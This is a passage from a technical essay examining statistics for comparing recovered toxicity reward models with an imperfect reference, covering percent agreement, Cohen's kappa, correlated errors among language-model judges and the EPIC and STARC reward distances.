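Joselowitz and colleagues attribute the poor models' results to the failed reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but a test with the cut-off at zero can't establish it for the 70M model. By contrast, the 410M poor model's scores cluster near 200 and −200, so moving the cut-off anywhere between those clusters would change very little.

The same problem affects a test in which Joselowitz and colleagues added random noise to the recovered models. The noise hardly changed the poor models' classifications because, as the researchers rightly point out, those models' average scores were so high, about 410 for the 70M model and 140 for the 410M model. A model that flags nothing will look robust unless the noise is large enough to push some scores below zero.

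### Raw agreement and percent agreement

The simplest comparison with a reference is raw agreement, the share of texts that both models flag or both leave unflagged. The 70M poor model agreed with the toxicity classifier on 64.2 per cent of the 500 test comments. It flagged none of them, so it matched the classifier only on the 321 comments that the classifier also left unflagged, as would any program that labels every comment non-toxic.

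The 410M good model, which catches 95 per cent of toxic comments, had 72.0 per cent raw agreement with the reference. The best of the four models therefore scores only eight percentage points above one that does nothing on this measure.

One can reconstruct the two-by-two table behind the 72.0 per cent agreement from other figures in the paper. The 410M good model flagged 303 of the 500 comments, 238 of them toxic and 65 non-toxic. The reference model left 321 unflagged, so it flagged 179. The comments that only the good model flagged must therefore outnumber those that only the reference flagged by 124. Since 72.0 per cent agreement leaves 140 disagreements, the good model alone flagged 132 comments and the reference alone flagged 8.

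| | Reference flags | Reference does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M good model flags | 171 | 132 | 303 |
| 410M good model does not flag | 8 | 189 | 197 |
| Total | 179 | 321 | 500 |

Positive percent agreement is the share of texts flagged by the reference that the tested model also flags, here 171/179, or 95.5 per cent. Negative percent agreement is the share of texts not flagged by the reference that the tested model also does not flag, here 189/321, or 58.9 per cent. These are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, with the reference's flags in place of human labels, but have different names because the reference also makes mistakes.

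Positive and negative agreement show how the models differ from the reference much more clearly than raw agreement does. The 410M good model flags nearly everything the reference flags and a great deal more. The 70M poor model has 0 per cent positive agreement and 100 per cent negative agreement because it flags nothing.

Results on the 1,500 training comments provide a check on this reconstruction. The reference model flagged 535 of them, and the 410M good model flagged 499 of those (93.3 per cent), close to the 95.5 per cent in the reconstructed table.

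The training figures also contain a discrepancy. The model flagged 899 training comments, so it alone flagged 400 and the reference alone flagged 36. Raw agreement is therefore 70.9 per cent, but Joselowitz and colleagues report 73.3 per cent, which is the figure obtained by counting only the 400 as disagreements and omitting the 36.

If the same slip affected the test figure, the true agreement there would be 68.8 per cent, with 156 disagreements, but another published figure rules this out. Joselowitz and colleagues report that the 410M good model was right and the reference wrong on 14.6 per cent of the test comments, or 73. With 156 disagreements, the reference would have been right on the other 83 and on 433 comments overall. But the reference flags only 179 comments, and 250 are toxic. Even if every comment it flags is toxic, it can be right on at most 429, made up of those 179 and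 the 250 harmless comments. The 72.0 per cent therefore seems sound.

The 70M good model agreed with the reference on 75.2 per cent of comments, a figure that takes several steps to derive. In the 410M model's 140 disagreements with the reference, the 410M model was right 73 times and the reference 67 times. The reference was therefore right about six fewer comments than the 410M model, or 417 in total. The 70M good model was right about 373. Joselowitz and colleagues report that it was right and the reference wrong on 8.0 per cent of comments, or 40. Both were therefore right on 333 comments, and the reference alone was right on 84, so the two disagreed on 124 of the 500 comments.

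The 70M good model therefore agrees with the reference slightly more often than the 410M good model does, although it is ten points less accurate against the human labels. It flags only 91 of the 179 comments that the reference flags, a positive agreement of 51 per cent. Its raw agreement is high because both it and the reference flag few comments.

### Cohen's kappa

Two classifiers that flag texts at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

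κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each classifier kept its flagging rate but flagged texts independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when the classifiers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

The 410M good model flags 60.6 per cent of the comments and the reference flags 35.8 per cent. If their flags were independent, both would flag 0.606 × 0.358, or 21.7 per cent, of the comments, and neither would flag 0.394 × 0.642, or 25.3 per cent. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 47.0 per cent. With an observed agreement of 72.0 per cent, kappa is (0.720 − 0.470)/(1 − 0.470), or about 0.47.

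For the 70M poor model, the chance that both models flag a comment is zero, and the chance that neither does is 1 × 0.642. The expected agreement equals the actual agreement of 64.2 per cent, so kappa is 0.

| Recovered model | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M poor | 64.2% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 70M good | 75.2% | 50.8% | 88.8% | 0.42 |
| 410M good | 72.0% | 95.5% | 58.9% | 0.47 |

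All of these figures are reconstructions except the raw agreement for the 70M poor model and the 410M good model. Kappa and raw agreement rank the two good models in opposite orders, but the difference is small. With 500 comments, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.40 to 0.55 for the 410M model and 0.34 to 0.51 for the 70M model, so neither has clearly better agreement.

The training comments are more informative for the 410M poor model. It flagged about 155 of the 1,500 and agreed with the reference on 65.7 per cent, barely more than the 70M poor model, which flagged none of them and agreed on 64.3 per cent. The 410M model's kappa is about 0.11.

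### How flagging rates affect kappa

Kappa depends on both how often the classifiers flag texts and how often they disagree. Suppose two classifiers judge the same 1,000 texts, flag the same number and disagree about 100.

| Share of texts each classifier flags | Texts both flag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

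In the bottom row, the classifiers agree on 90 per cent of the texts but flag none of the same ones, so a low kappa is appropriate. But the table also shows that a kappa from a balanced test set like the Jigsaw sample can't be compared directly with one from ordinary web text, where classifiers flag far fewer comments.

Kappa also can't reach 1 when two classifiers flag different numbers of texts. The 410M good model flags 124 more comments than the reference, so they must disagree on at least 124, and kappa can't exceed 0.53. They disagree on 140, so nearly all of their disagreement comes from how many comments the model flags. A lower cut-off might well improve agreement if the model mostly stopped flagging comments that the reference doesn't flag.

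The 70M good model flags 52 fewer comments than the reference but disagrees with it on 124. The highest kappa it could reach at its current flagging rate is 0.76. More of its disagreement is about which comments to flag than how many, so a new cut-off would be less likely to fix it.

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace Perspective API, which could change without notice, with a public classifier, so they measured how well seven candidates agreed with the API. They had no human labels for the comparison, so they chose a measure that treats neither classifier as the standard. Kappa is such a measure, since swapping the two classifiers leaves it unchanged, but positive percent agreement is not. If the 410M good model and its reference swapped roles, their positive agreement would fall from 95.5 to 56.4 per cent.

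Perspective flagged 55.7 per cent of the texts. The highest possible kappas in the table follow from the flagging rates.

| Candidate's training data | Texts flagged | Kappa with Perspective | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, three releases | 41.2% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| OLID | 75.6% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Collection of 13 data sets | 17.1% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| hate_speech18 | 18.6% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
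| MLMA | 87.8% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Davidson data | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Founta data | 6.0% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The best candidate, with a kappa of 0.66, is the RoBERTa classifier that Patel and colleagues used as their ground-truth reward. Suau and colleagues called this substantial agreement and adopted the classifier. Its raw agreement with Perspective is about 83 per cent, and its kappa is close to the highest possible given how often each classifier flags text. Both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data, which probably explains some of the agreement.

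By this standard, the 410M good model's agreement of 0.47 is moderate. It is well below the agreement between these two Jigsaw-trained classifiers and level with that of the candidate trained on OLID, a data set of offensive language. The comparison is rough because the texts and flagging rates differ.

Differences between low kappas can also be misleading. The classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets have kappas of 0.09 and 0.01 with Perspective, but both overlap with it only slightly more than chance would predict. Perspective flagged about 62 per cent of the texts that the Davidson classifier flagged and about 60 per cent of those that the Founta classifier flagged, compared with 56 per cent expected by chance. The kappas differ mainly because the Davidson classifier flags six times as many texts.

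## When the reference model is itself wrong

An agreement score counts every disagreement against the tested model, including those where the reference made the mistake. In the recovery experiment, the reference was wrong in 73 of its 140 disagreements with the 410M good model. Those 73 are 14.6 per cent of the test comments. Readers can work out the reference's own error rates from these and the other published figures.

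### The reference's error rates

When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the human label, so the reference was right in the other 67 disagreements. The rest of the table can be calculated from the model's 423 correct answers.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M good model right | 350 | 73 | 423 |
| 410M good model wrong | 67 | 10 | 77 |
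| Total | 417 | 83 | 500 |

The reference model's accuracy is therefore 417/500, or 83.4 per cent. To separate its misses from its false alarms, let TP be the number of toxic comments it flagged and FP the number of harmless ones. It flagged 179 comments in total, so TP + FP = 179. It correctly classified TP toxic comments and 250 − FP harmless ones, so TP + 250 − FP = 417. These equations give TP = 173 and FP = 6, so its sensitivity is 69.2 per cent and its specificity is 97.6 per cent.

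This derivation assumes that the 14.6 per cent is a share of all 500 comments and that every comparison used the same flags from the reference. On the 1,500 training comments, the same steps give a sensitivity of about 67 per cent and a specificity of about 96 per cent with the published agreement of 73.3 per cent, or about 70 and 98 per cent with the recalculated 70.9 per cent. Both pairs are close to the test figures, which gives the assumptions some support. The derivation also treats the human labels as correct, though some of the apparent errors may be the labellers' mistakes.

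In one example from Joselowitz and colleagues, the reference model failed to flag a toxic sentence, "Stop changing things on Fatal1ty's Wikipage, you prick." It scored the sentence 1.28, above the cut-off of zero. Without the last two words the score rose to 4.13, so the insult did lower the score, but not by enough to cross the cut-off. The 410M good model flagged the sentence with a score of −8.74, but it also flagged the harmless version, which it scored −2.27.

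### The score of a perfect classifier

A classifier that matched every human label would agree with this reference on only 83.4 per cent of the comments. Its kappa would be 0.67, its positive agreement 96.6 per cent and its negative agreement 76.0 per cent. The 410M good model's raw agreement of 72.0 per cent is about 11 points below that of this perfect toxicity classifier, although an exact copy of the reference would have scored 100.

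The reference is right on 417 of the 500 comments, so any model that agrees with it on more than 417 must share some of its errors. At 90 per cent agreement, which is 450 comments, they would share at least 33 errors. Above 83.4 per cent, higher agreement is evidence that a model resembles the reference, including in some of its errors.

### Predicting agreement from two sets of error rates

Suppose the two models err independently once the true label is fixed. Among toxic texts, knowing that the reference missed one then tells you nothing about whether the tested model missed it, and the same holds for false alarms among harmless texts. Let π be the share of texts that are toxic, Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, and T and R the tested model and the reference. Then

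positive agreement = [π × Se_T × Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_T)(1 − Sp_R)] / [π × Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)]

negative agreement = [π(1 − Se_T)(1 − Se_R) + (1 − π) × Sp_T × Sp_R] / [π(1 − Se_R) + (1 − π) × Sp_R]

The first numerator is the share of texts that both models flag, and the second is the share that neither flags, so their sum is the raw agreement. For the 410M good model, the first is 0.5 × 0.952 × 0.692 + 0.5 × 0.26 × 0.024 = 0.333, and the second is 0.369.

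| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive agreement | 92.9% | 95.5% |
| Negative agreement | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| Raw agreement | 70.1% | 72.0% |
| Comments both got wrong | 5.3 | 10 |

The observed agreement is higher because the models share more errors than independence predicts. If error rates stay fixed, each extra shared error raises agreement by two comments, because the models now both get one comment wrong and another right, where before they disagreed on both. The 4.7 extra shared errors therefore account for the whole gap of 9.5 comments. If the errors were independent, ten or more shared errors would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the excess is probably real. Ambiguous comments or wrong labels could cause it as easily as similarity between the models.

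The formulas also explain why the 70M good model agreed with the reference more often than the 410M good model did, despite being ten points less accurate. The 70M model and the reference both flag too little, so they agree on many toxic comments that both miss. They share 43 errors, and would be expected to share 38.5 even if their errors were independent, because the 70M model misses half of the toxic comments and the reference misses 31 per cent.

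### How medical testing handles an imperfect standard

Doctors have long had to evaluate new tests against older ones that are sometimes wrong. In a review of such studies, Walter and Irwig note that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard. They warn against the temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right, because this biases everyone else's estimated error rates. Taking the toxicity reference as the truth would similarly put the 410M good model's specificity at 58.9 per cent, when the human labels give 74.0.

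The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that developers use a reference standard, if one exists, to estimate sensitivity and specificity. If the standard is too costly to use on every patient, they can apply it to a subset and adjust the estimates. If no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one. If none of these options is possible, developers should instead report positive and negative percent agreement, along with the two-by-two table and a description of the comparison method. By that rule, a researcher with human labels for even some of the texts should use them.

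The guidance illustrates the danger with an example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an older one agree on 211 patients, or 95.9 per cent, but both are wrong about seven of those. The comparison therefore counts seven of the new test's eight errors as agreement. The new test's positive agreement with the older one is 90.9 per cent, but its true sensitivity is 86.3 per cent.

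Researchers often try to fix this with discrepant resolution. They apply a trusted test only to the patients on whom the first two tests disagree, then correct the older test's results. In the example, the trusted test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine disagreements, so the corrected table shows 99.5 per cent agreement. This is higher than the new test's real accuracy of 96.4 per cent because the table still counts the seven errors shared by both tests as correct answers. The FDA points out that tossing a coin to settle the disagreements would also raise the apparent agreement, since corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements.

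The same procedure would inflate the weaker toxicity model's accuracy most. If people relabelled only the comments on which each model disagreed with the reference, the 410M good model's apparent accuracy would be 86.6 per cent instead of 84.6. The 70M good model's would be 83.2 per cent instead of 74.6, because people would not relabel the 43 comments that it and the reference both got wrong.

To find shared errors, researchers must also check some of the agreements. Suppose they label 240 of the 500 comments: all 140 disagreements for the 410M model and a random 100 of the 360 agreements. If they find three shared errors among those 100 agreements, all 360 plausibly contain about 4 to 30, which puts the model's accuracy between 81 and 86 per cent.

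Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. In the FDA's example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients while keeping the error rates the same lowers positive agreement from 90.9 to 76.8 per cent. The next table shows the effect for the toxicity models by applying the formulas to a perfect classifier and to the 410M good model, assuming independent errors and unchanged error rates.

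| Share of texts that are toxic | Perfect: positive agreement | Perfect: negative agreement | 410M: positive agreement | 410M: negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.6% | 76.0% | 92.9% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 76.2% | 96.6% | 78.7% | 71.7% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 99.7% | 41.6% | 73.8% |

When toxicity is rare, most of the texts the reference model flags are harmless. A perfect classifier flags none of these harmless texts, so its positive agreement with the reference drops below that of a model that flags a quarter of all harmless text.

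### Estimating error rates without the truth

Statisticians have tried to estimate the error rates of both tests from their results alone, using latent-class methods that treat the true condition as a hidden variable. With two tests and one population, the two-by-two table supplies three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved this by applying both tests in two populations with different prevalences. The two tables supply six independent numbers for six unknowns, because the second population adds only its own prevalence.

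Hui and Walter's method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests to err independently given the true condition. The second assumption fails for the FDA's patients. The original group and the one with extra healthy patients have identical error rates and different prevalences, as the method requires. But applying it to the two tables gives the new test a sensitivity of about 98 per cent, when the true figure is 86, and the older test about 89 per cent instead of 78. The method can't detect when both tests miss the same patient, so it counts most of those patients as healthy.

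*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) covers the case where several observers record the same patients. The algorithm starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats until the estimates settle. Observers who often agree with the consensus count for more. The usual version assumes that observers' errors are independent, so several observers who make the same mistake can shift the consensus towards it.

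The FDA warns that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of sensitivity. It recommends reporting results from a range of models.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Independence is a poor assumption for language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, which compares two models' agreement with what their accuracies alone would produce. For plain yes-or-no answers it reduces to an older measure, error consistency:

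k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

c_obs is the share of texts on which both models are right or both are wrong. A perfect classifier has a k of 0 against any imperfect reference, and an exact copy has a k of 1. Against the toxicity reference, k is 0.26 for the 70M good model and −0.04 for the 410M good model. The negative value is consistent with the excess of shared errors found above because k does not account for which class the errors fall in. The 410M model's errors are mostly false alarms and the reference's are mostly misses, so the two sets of errors overlap less than the models' accuracies would suggest.

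Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, even among models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses would have matched a third of the time. They also used some models to grade others, and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct.

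Toxicity flags are yes-or-no labels, so two models that are both wrong about a text will agree, and it matters how often they err on the same texts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors on preference pairs in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs from RewardBench 2, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. Between frontier models and small open-weight ones it was 0.07, so a reference model of very different capability may share fewer errors with the model under test.

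Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. On safety pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the three frontier models matched the labels only 71 per cent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged the cases that a specialised model had confidently got wrong, and they repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. The paper considers a similar explanation, that the wording of the criterion may have pointed to a different answer from the human label.

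Replacing one reference model with a panel helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

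### Using a reference with known or bounded errors

A small labelled sample can do what the latent-class methods can't. Once researchers know the reference's error rates, they can put them into the agreement formulas and solve for the tested model's. For the 410M good model, with F as its false-alarm rate, the shares of comments that both models flagged and that it alone flagged give

0.346 × Se_T + 0.012 × F = 0.342

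0.154 × Se_T + 0.488 × F = 0.264

The correction gives a sensitivity of 98.0 per cent and a specificity of 76.8 per cent, compared with true values of 95.2 and 74.0. The specificity estimate is now within 3 points of the true value, whereas plain negative agreement was 15 points too low. The sensitivity estimate is slightly less accurate than it was without the correction, which still assumes independent errors.

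In practice the reference's error rates are themselves estimates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address this in a related problem. They combine a few human labels with many verdicts from an automated judge to estimate how often a language model's responses fail. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would use a single value for each error rate. If a judge caught 35 of 50 labelled failures, for example, its sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 62 and 76 per cent.

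A range that excludes the true rate biases the result, but the limits also keep the estimate from reaching implausible values when labels are scarce. The method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with other methods that pool all the judge's verdicts. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the strongest alternative.

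Labels also make results depend less on the choice of reference. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 language models by the scores of two different reward models. On everyday prompts with no correct answers, the two rankings correlated at only 0.25. In three other domains, where the reward scores were fitted together with right-or-wrong benchmark results, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.99.

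### Fidelity or correctness

Whether the reference's mistakes matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Joselowitz and colleagues want both to audit a language model's training and to detect toxicity. They treat the 73 comments that the 410M good model got right and the reference got wrong as a sign of "enhanced capability". That is the natural reading for toxicity detection, but for an audit all 73 are failures, because the recovered model does not match the reward it was meant to recover.

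An auditor who relied on the 410M good model would conclude that the original reward was negative for 95 per cent of toxic comments and 26 per cent of harmless ones. The real figures were 69 and 2 per cent. The auditor would miss the most important defect in the training signal, which was that it failed to penalise nearly a third of toxic comments, and would wrongly report that it penalised many harmless ones.

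A faithful copy of the reference model would miss the same 77 toxic comments. The 410M good model missed at most 10 of them. The 70M good model missed 41 to 43, but a model that missed half of all toxic comments at random would miss about 38 of the 77. So at a cut-off of zero, there is little sign that either model learned the reference's particular mistakes.

A defender of the method could reply that a language model's behaviour reveals its reward only on the kinds of text the model writes. If it never wrote anything like those 77 comments, no method could infer from its behaviour how the reward scored them. That would excuse the method, but the auditor would still not know how the reward scored such text.

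The evidence that the recovered models detect toxicity better than the reference is also weak. The paper says both are more accurate, but at the published error rates, the 70M good model is nine percentage points less accurate than the reference. The 410M good model classifies only six more comments out of 500 correctly, a difference that chance would often produce.

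## Testing whether two agreeing models draw the same distinctions

Two reward models can flag the same comments but differ in which comment they score as worst, how far its score is from the others, or which words affect that score. A flag shows only which side of the cut-off a score falls on. Researchers can compare rankings and score gaps using the scores they already have, but they usually have to change the texts to find out which cues a model relies on.

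### Rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of texts at a time. A pair is concordant if both models score the same text higher, and discordant if they don't. With no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.5 means the models order 75 per cent of the pairs the same way.

Suppose a reference and three other models score six texts and flag everything below zero:

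| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model A | −6 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | −10 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Model C | −1 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every model flags texts 1 to 3, so each has a Cohen's kappa of 1 with the reference. Models A and B keep the reference's order, but model C reverses it on each side of the cut-off. For model C, the nine pairs with one flagged and one unflagged text are concordant and the other six are discordant, so its tau is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2.

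If both models flag the same half of the texts in a large test set, Kendall's tau could still be as low as about 0. If they flag the same tenth, it could be as low as about −0.64, because the shared flags guarantee the same order only for the 18 per cent of pairs with one text on each side of the cut-off. When toxicity is rare, perfect agreement on flags is therefore very weak evidence that the models rank texts similarly.

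Joselowitz and colleagues report a tau of 0.40 for the toy task with toxic adjectives, where the maximum possible tau is below 1. The original reward was about +0.5 or −0.5 plus random noise. No model could predict the noise, so even a perfect recovery would order texts within each class at random and get a tau of about 0.5. If the researchers instead compared scores with plain labels, using the version of tau that corrects for ties, the maximum would be about 0.71. The reported value corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. In both cases, tau measures how well the recovered reward separates the classes, since the toy reward has no meaningful order within them.

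### Score gaps: EPIC and STARC

Tau doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which can matter in training. Suppose three replies score 0, 2 and 3 under one reward and 0, 1 and 3 under another. The order is the same, so tau is 1. A chatbot that always gives the middle reply averages 2 under the first reward and 1 under the second, while one that alternates between the worst and best replies averages 1.5 under both. Always giving the middle reply therefore scores higher than alternating under the first reward but lower under the second.

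Subtracting one model's scores from the other's is a poor way to compare gaps. Doubling all of one model's scores creates large differences without changing which behaviour it scores higher. The differences can also be very small when two models rank the behaviours in opposite orders, if both models' scores are tiny.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. They designed it for agents that move through a series of states and collect a reward at each step. In that setting, a developer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. The agent pays back on leaving a state what it gained on entering, so its best behaviour stays the same. EPIC removes such additions, known as potential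 shaping, and then computes

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of rewards. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A classifier's score depends only on the finished text, so it is a reward that depends only on the end state. For such rewards, EPIC's shaping step just subtracts the average. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to compute EPIC directly from the correlation between raw scores.

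Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. These also ignore differences that average out when an action's outcome is random. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all possible policies in the same order. For single texts, one version subtracts each model's average score, divides by the sum of the absolute values, and adds up the remaining differences:

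distance = Σ|sᵢ − tᵢ|, where sᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / Σ|rⱼ − r̄|

Here r is the tested model's score, r̄ is its average, and t is the reference's score after the same treatment. This distance runs from 0 to 2. In the six-text example, the measures give these results:

| Compared with the reference | Kappa | Kendall's tau | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (all scores doubled) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
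| Model B (same order, other gaps) | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Model C (other order) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

The next table shows which changes each measure ignores when the cut-off stays at zero.

| Change to one model's scores | Flags | Kendall's tau | EPIC and STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every score | can change | ignores it | ignore it |
| Double every score | stay the same | ignores it | ignore it |
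| Stretch some gaps, with no score crossing zero | stay the same | ignores it | detect it |
| Reorder texts on one side of the cut-off | stay the same | detects it | detect it |

Adding a different amount to the scores under each prompt shifts every policy's average reward equally, so it doesn't affect a full STARC metric. But it can change which replies are flagged by a single cut-off applied to all prompts, as the example with two prompts and four replies showed. Two models could therefore have a STARC distance of zero and still flag different replies. The simplified formula above pools all the texts, so it does detect such offsets.

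Skalse and colleagues argue that STARC tracks the consequences of using the wrong reward better than EPIC does. They compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in simulated environments, measuring how much reward an agent lost by optimising the wrong one. The correlation with that loss was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for STARC using the same distance measure, and 0.87 for STARC using absolute differences. The environments had 32 states and no text, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would hold for language models.

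### A better classifier that is further from its reference

Patel and colleagues measured classification performance and STARC distance for their method, Failure-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning. For each family of language models, they collected 20,000 pairs of completions, with one completion from the original model and one from its detoxified version, and trained a reward model to score the detoxified completion higher. They used a standard max-margin loss and a max-entropy loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with an adjustable scale.

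The new method adds a second scoring layer and trains it only on "failures", using a stricter loss. Patel and colleagues found failures in two ways. One used labels to identify texts that scored on the wrong side of zero. The other used no labels and picked pairs with small or negative gaps, starting with 20 per cent of the pairs and reducing the share to zero over 100 rounds.

| Loss | How failures were found | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
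|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | standard method, no failures | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy | standard method, no failures | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin | labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Max-entropy | labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin | small gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Max-entropy | small gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier, in the bottom row, has the second-largest distance from the reference. The variant with the smallest distance, 0.628, has a lower F1 than the standard max-entropy model. If the scores were normally distributed, a distance of 0.628 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80 with the reference, and 0.822 to about 0.66. A plausible explanation is that training hard on pairs with small gaps pushes apart texts that the reference scores almost alike, which could help separate the classes while distorting the gaps.

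The paper's text contradicts this table. The text says that the variant that needs no labels has the lowest STARC distance, with a reduction of up to 24 per cent compared with the standard methods. In the table, both variants that need no labels have larger distances than the standard methods, and the biggest reduction for either loss is 11 per cent. The only 24 per cent change from a standard method is an increase, from 0.686 to 0.850. The text also describes the new method's results as more stable across repeated runs, but the reported spread in STARC distance is larger for all four new variants than for the standard methods.

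Another problem with the distances is that the paper defines STARC in two ways. The main text gives the formula above, but the appendix rescales the reference's scores to fit the recovered ones and takes the mean squared error. Doubling the recovered scores quadruples that error, so a model could look less faithful only because its scores are larger. If the table uses the appendix's definition, its distances can't be compared across methods.

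### Where the two methods disagree

Patel and colleagues also compared the bottom-row model with the standard max-entropy model on 10,000 Jigsaw comments. Both models were right on 7,245 comments and both were wrong on 1,297. Only the bottom-row model was right on 1,001, and only the standard model was right on 457. The bottom-row model's accuracy was therefore 82.5 per cent, and the standard model's was 77.0 per cent.

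These counts also give the models' error consistency. The two were right or wrong together on 85.4 per cent of the comments. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be 0.825 × 0.770 + 0.175 × 0.230, or 67.5 per cent. Error consistency is therefore (0.854 − 0.675)/(1 − 0.675), or about 0.55. The models made the same mistake about three times as often as independent models would have. They still classified 1,458 comments differently, even though they were trained on the same kind of data with nearly the same loss.

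The differences depend on the type of toxicity. Patel and colleagues assigned the types with another classifier, Detoxify, and a comment can have more than one type.

| Type | Both right | Only the new model right | Only the standard model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 4,382 | 496 | 89 |
| Insult | 2,528 | 403 | 155 |
| Identity attack | 250 | 41 | 18 |
| Threat | 108 | 31 | 24 |

Among comments that at least one model got right, the two disagreed on 12 per cent of the obscene ones and 34 per cent of the threats. The models classify threats differently, but neither is clearly better, since the new model's lead of 31 to 24 could easily be chance. These disagreements barely affect overall agreement because threats make up such a small part of the test.

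In the last test, Patel and colleagues trained a small language model with the recovered rewards. Its rate of toxic output fell to about 6 per cent with the failure-aware reward and 9 per cent with the standard one, compared with 4 per cent with the original reward. They don't identify which failure-aware variant they used, so readers can't tell whether the improvement over the standard reward came with better classification or a smaller distance from the reference.

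### Which cues drive the score

One way to look for cues is to label texts for many features and estimate how much each feature adds to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* for two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on data for tasks such as summarising, and the later one was also trained on Anthropic's HH data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the HH texts for 19 features, including harmlessness and eloquence.

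The two models preferred the same response in 66 per cent of the pairs but scored harm in opposite directions. With the other features held constant, the earlier model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, while the later model scored it 2.09 points higher. These estimates rely on a language model's labels, and the method cannot easily separate features that tend to occur together.

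Editing a text gives more direct evidence, because everything except the edited words stays the same. Joselowitz and colleagues made ten edits to eight comments and recorded how the scores changed. The table shows five of the edits, with the scores before and after.

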